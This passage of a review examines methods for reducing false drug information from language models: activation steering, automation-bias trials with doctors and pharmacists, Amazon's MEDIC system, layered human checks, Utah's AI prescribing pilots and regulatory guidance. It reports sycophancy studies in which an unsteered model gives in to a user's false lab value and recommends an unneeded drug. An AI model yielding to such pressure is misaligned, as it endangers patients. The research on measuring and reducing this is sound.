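In *FactCheckmate*, Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent errors before the model wrote its first word. One small network reads the model's activations for the question and predicts whether the answer will be false. If so, a second network adjusts the activations. On questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the predictions were right 68% to 79% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o, used as a judge, rated the adjusted answers above the originals.

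That preference may mean little for doses, because a partly corrected dose could still be dangerous. The researchers used a model as judge partly because exact matching gave no credit for partial corrections, such as "May" when the answer was "May 2024". In one medical test with Llama 3.1 8B, the first network failed to flag 505 of 1,177 wrong answers, although it flagged only 9 of 185 right ones. When the researchers trained the network on one model and tested it on another, it did no better than chance, so a hospital that changed models would have to retrain it.

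Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering*, used a version of inference-time intervention that acts only when needed. Two detectors check the user's latest message for false claims and for pressure to agree, and their outputs determine how strongly the model is steered. In one example, a patient's record gave a blood result of 4.2 mmol/L, but the user claimed it was 6.2. The ordinary model accepted the claim and recommended the drug calcium gluconate, while the steered model kept to 4.2 and advised against the drug.

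The main test used 200 discharge summaries and false claims stated with increasing force. Without steering, MedGemma, a medical model with 4 billion weights, ended up agreeing with the false claim in 570 of 600 conversations. With steering, it went longer without agreeing in 551 conversations and agreed sooner in 12. Gemma 3, which has 12 billion weights, went longer without agreeing in 487 and agreed sooner in 48. On ordinary questions, the detectors rarely activated and the answers barely changed.

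The effect is large, but the correct facts were all in the patient's record, so the test measured resistance to pressure rather than recall of drug facts. Tripathi and colleagues used only a simple system prompt and did not test a protective instruction like the one that helped GPT-5 reject invented details. In a smaller comparison, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 5 resisted every false claim without steering.

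Steering did much worse when it had to correct medical answers. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied questions that Llama 3.1 8B usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. These errors seem ideal for steering, because the model can already produce the right answer. A probe could distinguish them from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, modestly better than the 66.7% from always guessing the more common type. Yet none of 29 ways of adding a fixed direction to the model's activations reliably improved accuracy on 1,273 US medical licensing questions. Steering every answer along a general direction from wrong to right lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points.

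Liu suggests that the model uses much the same directions for ordinary reasoning, so steering meant to fix one answer disturbs others. The same technique did change how often the model refused requests. Together with the results for MedGemma, this suggests that steering is better at changing a general behaviour, such as giving in to a user, than at correcting a particular fact. The probe was more useful for deciding when to abstain. When the system answered only the 60% of questions that the probe rated most reliable, accuracy rose by 5.5 points. Asking the model ten times and taking the majority answer raised accuracy across all questions by 7.4 points, but took ten times as much computation.

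### Access to the model and missing facts

All these methods need more than the text of an answer:

| Method | Access needed | Preparation | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-aware decoding | Token scores | Choose α | A second run of the model |
| DoLa | Scores from intermediate layers | Choose a range of layers | 1% to 8% more time |
| Inference-time intervention | Activations | Labelled true and false answers | Almost none |
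| FactCheckmate | Activations | Train two small networks | About 1% more time |
| Tripathi and colleagues' method | Activations | Matched good and bad answers, two detectors | 3% to 85% more time |

Many commercial services withhold token probabilities, and a customer who receives only text cannot read or change the model's activations. The company that runs the model could use these methods itself, but a hospital would need to run an open model on its own computers. The hospital would then have to compare the steered open model with a stronger commercial model that has the drug label in its prompt.

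Even with full access to the model, steering cannot supply a fact that the model never learned. Inference-time intervention adds the same direction whether the question is about metformin or digoxin, so that direction cannot contain either drug's dose. DoLa compares only the model's own layers, none of which contains the dose of a drug approved after the knowledge cutoff. Context-aware decoding can use a new fact only if a document in the prompt states it.

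This section does not cover methods that change the model's weights. These include model editing, which can add a fact, and the method in *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), which trains the effect of steering into part of the model.

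## Who checks the answer, and what do regulators require?

Steering, prompting, retrieval and automated checking all leave some false statements in a model's answers. Most plans for using language models in medicine therefore end with a person reading the output. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (Heydari and Alavi, 2026) reviewed 21 publications and found that human oversight was among the most frequent recommendations, but only five of the 21 were empirical studies. The best evidence on whether people notice false output comes from experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

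### Do professionals notice errors?

In a typical experiment, researchers plant errors in an AI's advice and measure how much worse people do. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They were free to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary reference works. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

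| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of the six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the gap in reasoning scores averaged 14.0 percentage points across all six cases (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors planted in three cases had no effect on the other three, the gap on the flawed cases was about 28 points. Every doctor had access to AI advice, so the trial doesn't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

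Experience helps only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
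| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Drug facts are easier to check than mammogram readings, so errors in them should be easier to catch. But checking still takes time, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) reports that people defer to a machine more as its output becomes harder to verify. For example, a doctor may trust the model's kidney-function limit for metformin rather than search a long label for it.

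Pharmacists check other people's work as part of their job, but bad advice still affects them. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) asked 30 American pharmacists to decide from photographs whether the pills in a bottle matched the prescription. Each made 100 decisions alone and 100 with advice from an image-recognition program, which is not a language model. Half of the pharmacists saw only whether the pills' features matched, and the others also saw how certain the program was. The researchers chose images that lowered the program's accuracy from 98% to 79%, so that it would make enough errors to study.

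| Pills and advice | Correct decisions, advice only | Correct decisions, advice and certainty | Correct decisions, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pills, program objects | 91.8% | 96.1% | 81.2% |
| Wrong pills, program approves | 76.7% | 83.3% | 81.2% |
| Right pills, program approves | 99.2% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Right pills, program objects | 81.2% | 86.2% | 94.6% |

Lester and colleagues conclude that showing the program's certainty protected pharmacists from approving the wrong pills, but the evidence is thin. Each pharmacist saw only two cases in which the program approved wrong pills, so the rates of 76.7% and 83.3% represent 23 and 25 correct decisions out of 30. The harm from false alarms is better established because each group made 240 decisions in false-alarm cases.

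In real clinics, doctors may rely on a model less than these experiments suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), a randomised trial with real patients, looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This suggests the doctors copied little, but it doesn't show how many false statements they would have caught. Doctors can also trust a model too little, as in the NOHARM study, where they left its good suggestions out of their plans.

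### Putting the source next to the claim

Checking should be easier if the relevant passage of the label appears beside the model's claim. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, tested such a system on 213 prescriptions from a Shanghai hospital. The system looks up each drug by its code, puts the text of its package insert into the prompt and uses a small open model, Qwen3-14B, to look for problems. Each alert comes with evidence from the insert, and a pharmacist accepts or dismisses the alert.

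Two junior pharmacists reviewed each prescription, one alone and one with the system, and swapped roles halfway through. Senior pharmacists had independently judged 62 of the prescriptions inappropriate.

| | Pharmacist alone | Model alone | Pharmacist with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate prescriptions caught, of 62 | 34 | 62 | 61 |
| False alarms, of 151 appropriate prescriptions | 9 | 15 | 5 |
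| Overall accuracy | 82.6% | 93.0% | 97.2% |

The pharmacists also worked about twice as fast with the system, taking 1.12 minutes per prescription instead of 2.33. In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that a pharmacist working with a model was 1.5 times as accurate at detecting serious prescribing errors as a pharmacist alone.

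Liu and colleagues did not test the same alerts without the supporting passage, so the benefit of showing it is unknown. Showing it did not eliminate automation bias, because the pharmacists accepted 5 of the model's 15 false alarms. The study also couldn't test the more dangerous failure, in which a model misses a problem and the pharmacist assumes the prescription is safe because there is no alert. The model missed none of the 62 inappropriate prescriptions, and the sample contained no confirmed contraindications or significant interactions. Liu and colleagues warn that busy pharmacists may check prescriptions without alerts less carefully, and they recommend auditing those prescriptions regularly.

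As with claim verification, false alarms matter more where errors are rare. If 5% of 1,000 prescriptions are inappropriate, a system that flags all of them and 10% of the others produces 50 correct alerts and 95 false ones. A pharmacist who has to dismiss about two in three alerts may start to dismiss correct ones too.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that a model's explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. This makes sense, since the model that produced the false claim also produces the argument for it. A passage from the label is different because its wording doesn't depend on the model.

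Neither helps much with omissions. *For the record* (2026), a review of automated medical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. A fixed checklist, with items such as kidney function and other medicines, would at least show the reader what to look for.

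### Judging first, and choosing what to check

Another design makes people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. A pharmacist who has already written "contraindicated at an eGFR of 25" will notice if the model's answer is different. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence for this design as mixed. It cites an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed more accurately when the advice came after their own judgement. But in a study by Fogliato and colleagues, veterinary radiologists who judged first rarely changed their minds and did worse.

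Kim, Rowell and colleagues tested how the timing of a program's advice affected 50 pharmacists' trust in it, but they don't report the effect on accuracy. When the program flagged the right pills as wrong, trust fell further if this contradicted a decision the pharmacist had just made. Having pharmacists decide before they see the advice also takes longer, so it makes most sense for a few dangerous drugs.

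A warning can direct a doctor's attention to a doubtful answer before the doctor has fully assessed it. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a traffic light and an average rating from three language models of different families for each recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial doesn't separate the effect of the traffic light from the effect of the general accuracy figure. The light would also stay green for any error that all three models share.

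Pharmacists have limited time to check answers, so they should prioritize those that could do the most harm. In the earlier invented example, 100,000 answers about digoxin led to 100 hospital admissions, and the same number about loratadine led to 2.4. Suppose that careful review prevents 80% of these admissions, and that pharmacists have time to review half of the 200,000 answers. If they choose at random, they prevent about 41 admissions. If they review every answer about digoxin, they prevent 80. A threshold on the model's uncertainty can narrow the choice further, but low uncertainty should not exempt answers about dangerous drugs from review, because a model can give the same wrong answer consistently.

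### An online pharmacy

Amazon Pharmacy provides an early example of a language model in live use with measured results. In *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe MEDIC, a system they built to prevent errors in directions such as "take one tablet by mouth once daily". Normally, a technician retypes the doctor's wording in a standard form and a pharmacist checks it. A typing error can be fatal. For example, some patients take methotrexate once a week, and taking the same dose every day can kill them.

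MEDIC adds a suggestion at the typing stage:

1. A set of rules tidies up the doctor's wording.
2. A small language model picks out the dose, route, frequency and other parts. The researchers had trained it on 1,000 directions that experts had labelled, plus variations on them.
3. A program assembles these parts into a direction, using a database of medicines. It stops if, for example, the frequency is missing, there are two different doses, or the route conflicts with the database.
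4. The technician accepts, edits or ignores the suggestion, and the pharmacist checks the result as before.

Training changes the model's weights, but the stopping rules and the human checks would work with any model. In a test on 1,200 prescriptions, MEDIC made fewer errors than a rival model because of its stopping rules. MEDIC produced a direction in about 80% of cases, and in those the rival, which was trained on 1.5 million directions, made 0.58 times as many errors as MEDIC. Over all 1,200 prescriptions, the rival made 1.51 times as many errors as MEDIC because it also wrote directions for the difficult cases, with misleadingly high confidence. An early version of Claude, given ten examples in its prompt, made 4.38 times as many errors as MEDIC.

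The researchers then used MEDIC in the pharmacy. Near misses, which are errors that a pharmacist catches before the medicine reaches the patient, fell by 33% (95% confidence interval 26% to 40%) compared with the pharmacy's previous software. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed.

Near misses are also an ambiguous measure, because they fall if technicians make fewer errors, but also if pharmacists catch fewer of them. Suppose technicians make 1,000 errors and pharmacists catch 90%, which leaves 900 near misses and 100 errors that reach patients. If pharmacists came to trust the system and caught only 60%, near misses would fall to 600, but errors reaching patients would quadruple to 400. Nothing in the study suggests that this happened, but ruling it out would require a count of the errors that reached patients.

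MEDIC can also warn a technician when the direction they typed differs from the doctor's. It flagged 95.1% of past near misses in an offline test, but it performed differently in live use. Pais and colleagues attribute the difference to unpredictable human behaviour, limits of the system and poor data.

### Three checks in a row

The pharmacy relies on several imperfect checks, as most safety systems do. Suppose an automated verifier, a technician and a pharmacist each miss 20% of false statements. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

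0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%

Out of 1,000 false statements, 8 would reach the patient. But some errors are hard for everyone to catch. Let h be the share of errors that all three checks always miss. If each check still misses 20% overall, and its other misses are independent, the share that gets through is

h + (1 − h) × ((0.2 − h)/(1 − h))³

| Errors that every check misses (h) | False statements that get through, per 1,000 |
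|---|---|
| 0% | 8 |
| 1% | 17 |
| 5% | 54 |
| 10% | 101 |
| 20% | 200 |

With h at 5%, nearly seven times as many errors get through as with independent checks. With h at 20%, the second and third checks add nothing. Metformin's old creatinine limit could easily be such an error, because two models may both have learned it and a pharmacist who trained before 2016 may remember it too. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (2026) also warns of correlated errors when one AI system evaluates another.

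Automation bias makes checks dependent in another way. A pharmacist who can see that the verifier and the technician have approved a statement may check it less carefully. Suppose the verifier misses 20% of errors, the technician misses 50% of those the verifier missed, and the pharmacist misses 70% of those both missed. Then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 7% of errors get through, almost nine times the figure for independent checks.

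Checks are more independent when they use different information. A program could compare each number with the current label, a second model could look for contradictions within the answer, and a pharmacist could compare the advice with the patient's record before seeing either result. More checks also mean more false alarms. If three independent checks each wrongly flag 10% of true statements, about 27% of true statements will get at least one false flag.

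### Loosening oversight in stages

A regulator can start with close supervision and relax it as evidence accumulates. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that in October 2026 the state approved an AI from the company Nolla Health that writes first prescriptions for acne under a doctor's oversight. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the year-long pilot has three stages:

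| Stage | Patients | Doctor's review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | 500 | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the system has issued them |
| 3 | Later patients | Reviews a sample each week |

The AI uses photographs of the face and structured medical data to choose a treatment, and it can only choose from treatments approved in advance. It cannot invent a drug or a dose, but it can still choose the wrong treatment for a patient. The pilot is limited to adults and to topical treatments such as creams, and it excludes severe acne, so most errors should do little harm.

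Nolla Health says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. This agreement rate doesn't measure accuracy, because clinicians may agree with a poor recommendation or disagree with a reasonable one. It would be more informative if compared with how often two clinicians agree with each other.

The early stages can detect common errors but not rare ones. If a doctor finds no serious errors in 100 prescriptions, the true rate could still be about 3%, and after 500 it could be about 0.6%. Weekly samples are also slow to reveal a problem. Suppose the system issues 200 prescriptions a week, one of which is seriously wrong, and a doctor checks 20 at random. The doctor would take ten weeks on average to find the first error, and by then about ten patients would have had the wrong treatment. This delay may be acceptable for an acne cream but would not be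 for digoxin.

An earlier Utah pilot involves more dangerous drugs. Since January 2026, a system from Doctronic has renewed prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April the state's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that it looked forward to involving the board more in vetting and overseeing such pilots. A separate Utah agreement, the Legion agreement, covers renewals of certain psychiatric medicines, such as antidepressants. The state waives some enforcement of its licensing rules under this agreement, but the department notes that the agreement does not waive liability if a patient is harmed.

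A state also can't waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the acne pilot raises the question of whether the software is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed FDA review before the pilot began.

### What the rules require

Five documents cover much of the use of language models with medicines. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* covers evidence that drug companies submit, and separate FDA guidance covers clinical decision software. The EU's draft Annex 22 covers drug manufacturing. The FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) have published ten joint principles for AI in drug development. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which brings together regulators, companies and researchers, has published a report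 on AI in drug safety monitoring (pharmacovigilance).

None of them sets a maximum rate of false statements.

| Document | Status | What it asks about factual error | What it leaves to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA framework for drug submissions | Draft from January 2025, not binding | Evidence that the output is credible for its particular use | Proposing the tests and the acceptable error |
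| FDA guidance on decision software | Final, revised in January 2026; explains a binding law | For exempt software, a basis that the doctor can review | Catching the error |
| EU draft Annex 22 | Draft, under revision | No language models in critical manufacturing tasks | Confirming the output in other tasks |
| FDA and EMA principles | Published in January 2026, not binding | Performance tests in proportion to risk | Choosing the tests and limits |
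| CIOMS report | Published in 2025, advisory | Validation and human oversight in proportion to risk | Deciding how much to check |

**Drug submissions.** The FDA's draft framework has seven steps, from defining the question and the model's role to deciding whether the model is adequate. DiMe, the Digital Medicine Society, explains that the evidence required depends on the model's influence on a decision and the consequences of a wrong one. For example, a language model that summarises reports of liver damage for a company has little influence if staff also read every original report. If the summary alone determines what the FDA sees, the model has a lot of influence and omitting a case has serious consequences. The law firm Sterne Kessler lists the difficulty of verifying a model's output among the problems the framework addresses. The draft excludes uses that only save time, such as help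 with writing a submission, as long as they don't affect patient safety or the reliability of results. In mid-2026, the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still listed the January 2025 draft.

**Decision software.** US law exempts some software from regulation as a medical device if it supports a health professional's decision, does not analyse medical images or signals, and lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendation. A system that shows the metformin label next to its advice could qualify, but one that gives only the advice would have more difficulty. Software for patients can't use this exemption. A system that issues prescriptions before a doctor sees them, as in the second stage of the acne pilot, does not seem to qualify either.

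The exemption relies on professionals checking the basis when they can, but the experiments on automation bias suggest that they often don't. The guidance also does little for patients who ask a general chatbot about a dose, as in the French agency's alert, because whether a product is a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it for.

**Manufacturing.** Draft Annex 22 allows only models that don't change during use and always give the same output for the same input. PharmTech (2026) reports that the draft explicitly rules out generative AI and language models for critical tasks, and makes qualified staff responsible for confirming the output in other tasks. It is the strictest of the five documents, but the final version may be less strict. At a meeting in February 2026, industry representatives asked EMA to allow language models in critical manufacturing tasks if companies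 manage the risks well. The agency's 2025 consultation also suggested support for enabling the technology. EMA held a workshop on the issue on 30 June and 1 July 2026, but had not announced a final text by then.

The ten joint principles call for a clear statement of what a model is for, good records of its data, and monitoring throughout its life, but don't mention particular error rates or types of hallucination. EMA's 2024 principles for regulators' own use of language models tell staff more directly to think critically and cross-check outputs. The CIOMS report distinguishes between a person who approves each output and one who supervises the system as a whole. This distinction matters a lot to a pharmacovigilance team, because a person who compares each summary with the original report can notice that 5,000 mg has become 500 mg, an error that a supervisor can't spot from monthly error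 rates alone.

### How much error is tolerable?

One view is that a model should be at least as accurate as the people it assists or replaces. People make many mistakes with medicines. Pais and colleagues cite a dispensing error rate of 1.5% and an estimate of 51.5 million errors a year in US community pharmacies. Working alone, the pharmacists in the Shanghai study missed 45% of inappropriate prescriptions, and those in the pill experiment missed 19% of wrong pills. If a system would do better, rejecting it because it sometimes errs leaves patients worse off. Some patients would otherwise get no advice at all, which can also be dangerous.

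Pharmacists and chatbots have to be compared on the same task. A dispensing error rate of 1.5% is a share of prescriptions, so it can't show whether it would be acceptable for 1.5% of the claims in a chatbot's answers to be false. The pharmacists' experience also matters, since those in Shanghai had worked for only one or two years, and Liu and colleagues caution that senior staff might gain less from the system.

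Others argue for a stricter standard for machines. Different pharmacists tend to make different mistakes, but a model that has learned an eGFR limit of 20 for metformin, instead of 30, may give the same wrong advice to every patient between those values. A company can correct the error for everyone at once, but only after somebody notices it. A model also can't lose a licence for negligence as a pharmacist can, so the blame for its mistakes may fall on a reviewer who had a minute to check each answer.

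Automation bias can also let more errors reach patients even when a model is more accurate than people. Suppose people make errors in 1.5% of cases and a colleague catches 80% of them, so errors reach patients in 0.3% of cases. A model makes errors in only 1% of cases, but reviewers trust it and catch only half of them, so errors reach patients in 0.5% of cases. If reviewers still caught only half, the model would need an error rate of 0.6%, less than half the human rate, to match the human system.

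The fairest comparison is therefore of how many severe errors reach patients under each whole system, including the people who check. On that basis, a stricter standard for the model itself is justified wherever its output makes reviewers less careful or its errors repeat across many patients. Showing that a model meets such a standard takes a lot of evidence. To show with 95% confidence that severe errors occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases, reviewers would need to examine about 3,000 cases without finding one, five times as many patients as in the first two stages of the Utah acne pilot.
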